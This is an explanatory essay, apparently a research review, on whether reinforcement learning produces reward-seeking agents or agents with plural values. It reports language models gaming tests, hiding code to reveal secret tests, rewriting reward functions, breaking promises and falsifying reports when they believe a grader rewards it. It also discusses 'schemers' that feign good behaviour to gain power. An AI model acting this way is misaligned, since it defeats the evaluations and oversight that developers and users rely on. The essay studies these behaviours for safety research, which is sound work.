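By 2025 language models often cheated on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which covers both specification gaming and reward optimization. In specification gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in how its task is scored, such as by writing code that prints the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. In reward optimization, the agent tries to raise its reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner says that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

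Some definitions of reward hacking don't mention motive. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* discusses one in which a model hacks its reward if it does something its developers didn't want and the reward function it was trained on scores that behavior highly. To tell whether a model has done this, one would have to know its training history.

The line between specification gaming and reward tampering isn't always clear. A commenter on Turner's reassessment described an AI that was told to make a program run faster and altered the timer to report zero seconds. Another replied that the reward function reads the timer much as it would read a camera, so altering it is still specification gaming. The tidying robot is a similar case. It could deceive the trainer who presses the reward button by sweeping rubbish under the rug, or it could press the button itself, which is one step closer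 to the reward signal. A robot that pursued reward might do either, depending on which was easier.

Language models now often write out their reasoning before answering, in a *chain of thought*, but this reasoning doesn't settle their motives either. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying the way AIs talk in its pretraining text. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

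He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer, and he published criteria for judging his forecasts. The first would fail if a credible published result showed an RL-trained system that met three conditions. The system chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time in varied situations. It learned to do this through standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. It also tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it. The second forecast adds a test of where the behaviour came from, such as whether it also appears in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI.

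The third condition, tampering, makes the first forecast more likely to come true than it would be under the definition in his 2022 essay, which required only that a model choose reward over its tasks. A model could give up every task for reward and still not count if it never tampered with anything. So the forecast could come true even if the view usually contrasted with his, that training makes agents want reward, was right in the sense that matters for plural values.

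### Models that cheat

Turner's main evidence is an experiment that Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained Claude on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear, and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He thinks this is what his essay predicted.

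The result counts against a strong and general desire for reward in that model, but it is weak evidence about later models. A model that wanted reward would also have left the function alone if it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to get into trouble. Developers also used far less reinforcement learning in 2024 than they do now.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2025 that training in which a model earned reward by cheating on coding tasks could make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Trainers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. Cheating earns the same reward with or without this instruction, so what a model learns from the reward depends on how it interprets the act. A desire for reward alone wouldn't obviously explain the difference in behavior.

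Newer models seem to cheat more deliberately. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits through random exploration, with recent ones that work out how they will be evaluated and plan multi-step cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

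METR tried to measure the longest task, in the time a person would need, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating this often shows that the model has a strong interest in passing. A model that wanted reward would look for the secret tests, but so would one that wanted to pass them, or one that had come to think of passing them as the job.

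### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A direct test would change only what the model believes earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, came close to this. It studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

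The researchers first chose matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in Python, which treats them alike. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts about a world where the automatic grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then counted how often each copy used single quotes. If the first copy uses them much more often than the second, the model's choices depend on what it thinks the grader rewards.

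The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted. In early trials the researchers described only one party's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt because models often recognise a stated conflict between grader and user as a test. Some models then side with the user because they expect that to score well.

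To check the method, they trained three copies of another OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users still leaned towards the grader in three of four kinds of test.

As reinforcement learning went on, o3 followed the grader more over 14 sets of coding tasks, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or EU law. o3's behavior changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other.

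The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it couldn't finish its coding task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
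| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The pattern held in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

The last column is the closest case so far to Turner's choice between reward and the task. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up on the task, even though it also believed that the company's leadership wanted the task done. Højmark and colleagues also give a simpler example, which they picked because it was striking. A user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded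 even ones, and the late version ignored the user.

These results make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning never gives a model a motive concerned with reward. They don't meet Turner's criteria, because the promise test involved no tampering. They also come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the model in other ways. The researchers tried to rule out some simpler explanations of the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

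Their measure also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it only as a way to avoid retraining or gain influence later.

In one of Anthropic's reports on its own models, cited by Højmark and colleagues, researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they weakened its influence, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than a chain of thought because it shows that the model was using the representation. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about scoring and oversight during part of their reinforcement learning, which it calls *metagaming*. Reasoning about a grader does not prove that a model wants its approval, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, quotes the OpenAI researchers' statement that successful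 cheating in training stayed very rare over the same period.

### Which motives survive training

The strongest general argument that training produces reward-seeking is about selection. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) present it alongside its rivals in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI's decisions as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does, and ask which patterns cause actions that lead training to strengthen them. They define a pattern's fitness as how much the actions it causes help it keep its influence until the AI is deployed. Three kinds of motive can maximize fitness.

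| What the AI wants | Why training strengthens it | What it might do after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, or something close to it | It does whatever scores best | Go on acting as if someone might be scoring it |
| A distant goal that needs influence | It scores well so that developers will release it | Try to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of motives tuned to the training tasks | Each motive earns reward where it applies | Anything from behaving as before to seeking power, depending on the mixture |

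They call the second kind of AI a *schemer* and the mixture a *kludge*. The table leaves out an AI with exactly the motives its developers intended because, if the reward is flawed, that AI scores a little worse than these.

A robot with a mixture of desires can do as well as one that wants only reward. In the rug example, the robot that wanted only the +1s swept rubbish under the rug and finished ten rooms in 95 minutes, while the one that wanted clean floors took 100. A third robot that likes clean floors in ordinary rooms, and rubbish under the rug in rooms that have one, would also take 95 minutes. Selection would favor it as much as the first robot, although it never thinks about reward.

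If the trainer adds a room with a large cupboard, the reward-seeking robot sees at once that it could hide the rubbish there, while the mixed robot tidies the floor as usual and takes twice as long. Training then favours whatever tendency the mixed robot has to think about reward. The same happens with every new trick, which Mallen and Shlegeris regard as a key reason to doubt that an AI's motives will be very piecemeal.

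They also give reasons why the mixture might survive. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as a reward model and a set of tests, and then one motive for each would be enough. Acting on a specific taste is quicker than working out what a grader will reward. Training usually stops well short of perfection, so motives the model learned in pretraining can keep much of their influence. Many current models finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward.

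Developers also select among agents, which counts against a simple desire for reward. They could truthfully offer the tidying robot a reward of +100 for smashing a window. A robot that wants reward would smash it, and the developers would retrain or scrap it. A robot that wants influence would leave the window alone to avoid being retrained or scrapped. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might care about the reward that follows a single action and not about the total for the whole task. "Wanting reward" therefore covers several goals, which would be hard to tell apart through training.

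*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, explains why an AI's motive matters even when other motives would produce the same behaviour in training. A capable AI that wanted reward would look for inventive ways to get it. One that cheated only because of a few tastes that had been rewarded in training would be unlikely to carry out a plan unlike anything it had done before. The follow-up also says that the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more than anything in the table.

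A desire for reward can be one of several values in an agent. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. This kind of reward-seeking would be strongest in the situations that reinforced it, as shard theory predicts for the desire for juice or friendship.

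However, the model can't show that such a mixture amounts to plural values. Mallen and Shlegeris count almost anything that influences an action as a motivation, even a preference for closing a bracket after opening one, and they acknowledge that this definition can describe any behaviour. The robot that prefers rugs might only have a habit, and its trainer could test this by moving the rug, as with the bin.

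## What tests on trained networks show about their values

Researchers have tested what trained networks value by training a small agent with one reward, moving the source of that reward, and watching where the agent goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent sees only the screen image. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave any reward. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, using PPO, one of the methods that Turner's essay covers.

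Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. The agent learned to do this reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

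An agent that has learned only to run right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can hide that it isn't seeking them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small lead plausibly came from avoiding hazards. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary algorithm as the solution, but the comparison with the random policy doesn't depend on it.

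When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the test levels, and randomizing more levels increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, found that spreading the coins over the right-hand 20% of each training level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins wherever they were.

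This result counts against the third premise of the argument for plural values, that an agent that earns reward in many situations ends up with many values. When the coin was always at the end, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run right. When the coin appeared in many places, only going for the coin earned reward in all of them, and the agent learned to do that. Rewarding the same thing in more varied circumstances made the agent's goal more accurate without giving it more goals.

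The experiment also provides evidence on whether agents pursue reward. PPO trains an *actor*, which is the policy, alongside a *critic*, which is a value function. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest prediction would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

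So the actor did not pursue the coin, which would have earned reward, or the situation in which its critic predicted the most reward. Turner would expect something like this. But the agent had no memory, never observed its rewards, and was never required in training to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so it had little chance to become a reward optimizer.

In CoinRun, the critic favoured one thing and the actor pursued another, so a value function shouldn't be treated as a list of what an agent wants. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied a PPO agent trained for 10 billion steps in the survival game Crafter. It changed one part of what the agent observed, such as its food level, and recorded how the critic's forecast of future reward changed. The value the critic gave to cows and water depended on how much the agent had eaten and drunk. Training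 on a single reward can therefore produce forecasts that are very sensitive to circumstances. These forecasts don't show what the agent was trying to get, though, because its actor may not have pursued what its critic favoured.

### A mouse with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. The researchers then varied the position of the cheese within a larger and larger region around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

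Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these intermediate agents more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which Turner supervised. The network has 3.5 million parameters. In training, its only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

The researchers varied the cheese's location and looked at mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In 5,239 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

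Mini and colleagues then tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing "yes" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making more than a third fewer errors. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner and if it was close to the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

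The straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an efficient mouse, because cheese on the other side of a wall may be one square away but thirty steps by the only path. If the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close, its goal resembles a shard, which is strongest when the relevant thing is in view. However, this part of the evidence is weak. Removing the straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the same analysis was run on thirteen networks with different training regions, this distance had either no weight or a weight in the opposite direction in four of them. The other two distances mattered in the expected direction in all thirteen.

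### Editing the network

Mini and colleagues also examined the 32,768 numbers, or *activations*, that the network holds about halfway through, arranged in 128 grids called channels. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high at the place corresponding to the cheese. To check that the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

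Without any further training, researchers could often make the mouse ignore the real cheese by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The mouse then headed for the place that corresponded to the edit. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The edits failed more often at places far from the path to the top right corner.

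Another kind of edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese at the decision square. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Applying both edits at once produced both effects.

These experiments support the claim that the two goals are at least partly separate in the network, since the researchers could change one without undoing their change to the other. But they don't show that the edit made the mouse want cheese less. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so the mouse may have stopped perceiving the cheese. A tidying robot that couldn't see bins would also stop filling them, however much it liked full bins. Adding the cheese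 difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, which also fits the idea that the edit affects what the network perceives.

### Are these values, cues or habits?

The tidying robot's trainer can tell a goal from a habit by moving the bin. The mouse does well on a similar test with cheese, reaching it in new places through mazes it has never seen, so it hasn't just memorised a route. It also does well when the test is about the corner, which it can reach through new mazes too.

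Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether an agent is heading for a goal or reacting in a fixed way to what is in front of it. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be in each case. They tried it on paths they generated by rule in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path going efficiently to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and a probability of 7% for a path that wandered. They add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and they didn't apply it to the CoinRun or maze networks.

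*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing an agent's intentions by changing its surroundings. If an agent runs to the end of a level in order to get a coin, it should stop doing so when the coin is directly in front of it. An agent trained with the coin always at the end kept running anyway, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so by the same test it did intend to. According to the paper, the test requires that the agent and its observers share a model of the environment and that the observers can intervene enough.

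Both tests separate goals from fixed reactions, but neither shows whether an agent pursues something for its own sake. Another game by Langosco and colleagues is the most informative of these small experiments on that question. In it, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. It earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and an agent that grabbed every key it saw would do well.

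The researchers then reversed the proportions, using five chests and ten keys, so that five of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing that instead of opening chests.

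Keys were useful to the agent only for getting reward, but it kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful. It also sometimes opened chests, so a reward for one thing seems to have left it with two goals. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' simulations similarly helped because it gave their agent feedback much sooner than food did.

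But the chute test required the tidying robot to understand what the chute did. The key collector had no memory and had never seen a maze with more keys than chests, so it may have been unable to work out that some keys were useless. If it had no way of representing what keys are for, the question of whether it wants them as a means or as an end has no clear answer. The mouse has the same problem. It steers flexibly towards two things, which is more than habit, and in that sense it has two goals. But this falls short of what people usually mean by caring about something for its own sake.

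### Three hundred agents and one kind of reward

These studies each examined a few agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find out how training history determines what an agent pursues. Each agent started from random weights and had to reach an object in an 8 × 8 maze. Reaching it gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, so an agent might be trained only to find red crosses. Many agents went through two stages of 3 million steps, each with a different object.

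After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that the agent had never seen. Training doesn't require an agent to be consistent about such pairs, so they tested whether its choices were. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite 89.7% of the time.

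The agents trained only on red crosses preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Across all the agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it preferred colour. Which features of a rewarded object an agent picks up therefore seems to depend on details of the objects and the set-up.

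Values from the earlier stage of training often persisted. An agent that first learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and liked crosses too. Brown and Young explain such results with a simple model in which an object's worth to the agent is the sum of the worth of its features. Training on an object raises the worth of its features until the agent reliably pursues the object.

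In a simplified version, every feature starts with a value of 0, the agent learns about all features equally fast, and training on an object stops when the values of its colour and shape add up to 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
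| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the value of a red cross has to rise by only 1, and its two features share that increase equally. The agent therefore likes red more and crosses less than it would have without the first stage. This matches what Brown and Young observed, as does the difference between the last two rows, which comes only from the order of the stages. Their full model also accounts for the agent learning some features quickly, such as crosses, and for training on one feature affecting the worth of another. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%, and one that used both stages but not their order was right in 87%, so including the order improved predictions little overall.

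These agents are a much cleaner case than a language model because they had not been trained on text and their only feedback was one number. Many of them came to pursue several different things. Reaching either object ended the episode, so going to a diamond couldn't have been a means of reaching a cross.

The agents that pursued both diamonds and crosses had been rewarded for both. The reward came through the same channel throughout, but Brown and Young changed what earned it between stages. Each goal could therefore be a copy of one stage's standard, just as an agent's goals could copy the separate parts of a reward that blends accuracy and politeness. The agents trained in one stage are a better test of a single standard, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret. An agent that likes red things and crosses after training on red crosses might have two values, or it might have only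 one, reaching things that look like red crosses.

CoinRun and this study suggest that two kinds of varied training, often conflated in the argument for plural values, have different effects. An agent rewarded for the same thing in more varied situations can learn to ignore everything that doesn't matter, and so end up with fewer goals, while an agent rewarded for different things in different situations tends to acquire a goal for each. Brown and Young also found that agents whose training involved more colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object.

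Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent, with one type of network, one training method and one game. They also averaged scores over many mazes, so the scores don't show whether an agent preferred whichever object was closer, as the mouse may have done.

### Asking language models what they prefer

Language models are easier to test in some ways because they can answer questions about their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, to be answered only with "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over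 the other.

They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which represents how much the model's view of it varies. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

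Larger models were more decisive, and a utility function described their preferences better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers form a circle. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems as they grow, and that these systems do more than repeat biases in the training data.

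The result is evidence of consistent preferences, but it doesn't show how many values a model has. The robot that ranked situations by 3C + 2B had two ends, and its preferences were perfectly consistent. A model that cared only about human welfare could also be consistent, ranking the parrot and the property rights by their effects on people. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to find out why the model ranks the outcomes as it does, for example by telling it that an outcome will no longer have one of its usual effects and seeing whether the model ranks it differently.

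The answers may also reflect how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized surveys meant to measure which culture's values a language model shares on similar grounds. They tested whether the results come from the model or from the survey's design, whether a model that matches a culture on a few issues also matches it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations in these surveys and called for systematic robustness checks.

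Cultural surveys aren't the same as choices between 500 outcomes, so this doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who took precautions such as presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders. But those precautions have limits. If a model always picks option A, whatever it describes, averaging over both orders gives every outcome a probability of 50%. The method would then treat the model as indifferent, even though it strongly prefers the letter A. A model might also rank outcomes consistently when it has to answer "A" or "B" but rank them differently when it writes freely.

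*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict others. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The original finding of consistency therefore seems solid for questions of this form. The test doesn't address the objection about wording, because the predicted choices were of the same kind as the fitted ones.

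The paper then used these rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models did. Preferred outcomes did not work as incentives, which makes it harder to call the preferences values. If a robot said that it preferred clean floors to full bins but wouldn't drive any further to clean a floor, we would doubt that it valued clean floors. But it is also possible that a language model doesn't believe its performance will bring about the outcome on offer, or that it is already doing as well as it can.

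Asking a model which state of the world it would prefer may also show what it judges to be good rather than what motivates it. People's judgements about the experience machine raise the same difficulty.

### Watching what models do

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying choices instead of answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests which of two real tasks a model prefers. Its review of earlier work describes a 2026 comparison of stated and revealed preferences in language models, which found only moderate coherence. That is much less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues reported, since they found almost no circular preferences in the largest models they tested. The difference suggests that a model's answers to survey questions are more consistent than its conduct.

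*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified values expressed in real conversations with language models and arranged them into a hierarchy. Such conversations avoid the artificial choice between two given options, and they can show how expressed values vary with the subject. For example, a model might stress safety when asked about medicines and precision when asked about code.

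A model may express a value without pursuing it for its own sake. A model whose only goal was to please its users would also stress safety to a worried patient and precision to a programmer. Real conversations cover a wide range of situations, but users decide what comes up and seldom set two of the model's apparent values against each other in a controlled way.

Conflicts between values are more revealing. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), cited in AI Revealed Preferences, tested for preferences by exploring trade-offs. But such conflicts can also mislead, as the promise experiment on OpenAI's o3 shows. The late version seemed to value finishing the task more than honesty, until Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about the grader. A fixed trade-off between the two doesn't explain that reversal, so the model probably pursued at least one of them for the sake of something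 else.

A test for plural values in a language model therefore has to vary what the model believes about consequences as well as its options. Suppose a model usually keeps its promises and finishes its tasks. If it still gave some weight to each after learning that neither affected its grade, its users' approval or its chances of being retrained, that would be good evidence that it valued both for their own sake.

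### Where a language model's values come from

Even a convincing demonstration that a language model has plural values would be weak evidence that a single reward can create them, because any of those values could have come from its pretraining text, the example answers its trainers chose, or a reward that blends several objectives.

*Value Drifts* (2025) examined when the values that models express change after pretraining. It found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set these values, which persisted through later stages. *Preference optimization* trains a model to favour the answers that people or programs preferred over the ones they rejected. With common datasets, it changed the values very little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. For instance, if two answers to a question about immigration take the same position but one is better written, the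 training favours good writing without changing the position.

The researchers then made artificial datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values. Preference optimization on these datasets could override the values that fine-tuning had set. This is what we would expect if models copy the standards in their feedback. It doesn't show that rewarding a model for one thing can make it value another.

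The same difficulty applies to Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. Scale may produce something like a value system, or a larger model may be better at working out and maintaining the views of the kind of character that its training text and examples describe. Neither explanation requires the coherence to come from the reward. A simple check would be to ask a model the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, and to count only the difference as a possible effect of reward.

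### An experiment that would isolate the reward

Small agents and language models have opposite weaknesses as evidence. We know exactly where a maze agent's goals came from, but the agent may understand too little for us to tell its ends from its means. A language model can understand that keys have become useless if someone tells it so, but it has also read about keys and people who hoard them, so if it keeps collecting keys, the habit may come from that text rather than from reward.

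A good experiment with small agents would start from random weights, as Brown and Young's did, and use a reward that tracked one thing throughout. Suppose an agent with a memory gets +1 for opening a chest. It trains on some mazes where it needs a key, some where it has to pull a lever, and some where it must light a lamp to find the chest. If the argument for plural values is right, the agent will come to care about keys, levers and lamps, each mainly in the mazes where it was useful. The rival prediction is that it will care only about chests, because they are what all the mazes have in common.

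The researchers would then need to make keys useless and be sure the agent knew it. They couldn't teach this by training it on mazes where keys do nothing, because that training would itself discourage the agent from collecting them. Instead, they could use a sign that means "everything here is already open". During training, the sign would appear only in mazes with levers and lamps, so the agent learned what it meant. The agent would first see the sign and a key in the same maze after training had stopped. An agent that wanted keys only as a means should leave the key alone and go straight to the chest. If it took a long detour for the key, through a maze it had never seen, it would be acting like the tidying robot that carries rubbish past the chute to fill a bin.

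A detour could still mean that the agent hadn't applied the sign to keys. To rule that out, the researchers could test the agent when a key and the chest were equally close. If it ever tried the chest first, that would show it knew the chest was open. They would also need comparison groups.

| Group | What earns reward | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main group | Opening a chest | Whether one standard leaves several ends |
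| Two standards | Opening a chest or collecting a key | What an agent looks like when keys are rewarded directly |
| Keys never useful | Opening a chest, with keys lying around | Whether agents are drawn to keys for other reasons, such as their colour |
| One kind of maze | Opening a chest, always with a lever | Whether variety increases or reduces the number of ends |

For a language model, the experiment would begin with several copies of one pretrained model. One copy would be rewarded for one checkable thing, such as a correct proof, across many kinds of task. Another would get the same training, but with the rewards shuffled at random among its answers, so any change in its values would come from the training process rather than from what the reward tracked. Researchers would measure both copies' values before and after training, using questions in several wordings and choices with real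 consequences. The result would be interesting if a copy came to value, for its own sake, something that the pretrained model had not valued and the reward did not track. For instance, the copy trained on proofs might start giving up correct answers for short ones, even after learning that length had no effect on correctness or reward.

Among studies of small agents, Brown and Young's comes closest to testing whether means to a reward become ends in themselves. They isolated the reward from any influence of text and measured preferences systematically, but they always rewarded the object itself, so their agents had no means that could have become ends. Langosco and colleagues' agents had such a means in the keys they used to open chests, but the study lacked comparison groups and a test of what the agents understood. Among language-model studies, *Value Drifts* separates the effects of different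 stages of training, which is essential for this test, but it examines feedback that expresses many standards rather than a reward that tracks one.

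## Whether several values merge into one

Suppose an agent rewarded only for opening chests comes to care about keys, levers and lamps, each mainly in the mazes where it was useful. It may not keep these plural values after training ends. A more capable agent could notice that its values conflict, and then plan around the conflicts or change itself to remove them. Many AI researchers expect this to make the agent's values more unified, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes time and resources.

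### Paying to go in circles

Suppose the tidying robot has come to value clean floors, full bins and quiet. Each evening its pass lets it into one room. The table shows how well each room serves each value, in points that the robot cares about equally.

| | Kitchen | Hall | Lounge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean floors | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Full bins | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Quiet | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the robot prefers whichever of two rooms is better for two of its three values. It then prefers the kitchen to the hall (floors and quiet), the hall to the lounge (floors and bins), and the lounge to the kitchen (bins and quiet), so its preferences form a cycle.

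The robot starts with the lounge pass and 50 units of battery charge. The caretaker offers to swap the lounge pass for the hall pass in exchange for 1 unit, and the robot accepts. It gives up another unit to swap the hall pass for the kitchen pass, and a third to swap the kitchen pass for the lounge pass. It now has the pass it started with and 47 units. After 16 rounds it has the lounge pass and 2 units, which may not be enough to drive to the lounge. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The robot needs charge for everything it does, so it is worse off by all three of its values. The circle comes from the counting rule, since none of the three values is circular on its own.

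Context-bound values can cause the same kind of waste without a caretaker. Suppose the robot wants to spend the evening in the kitchen or the corridor, whichever it is in at the moment, and loses 1 unit each time it changes its plan for the evening. If its work takes it into each place ten times a day, it could lose 20 units a day. Pope and Turner's baby would have a similar problem if she kept turning between the juice and the smiling adult.

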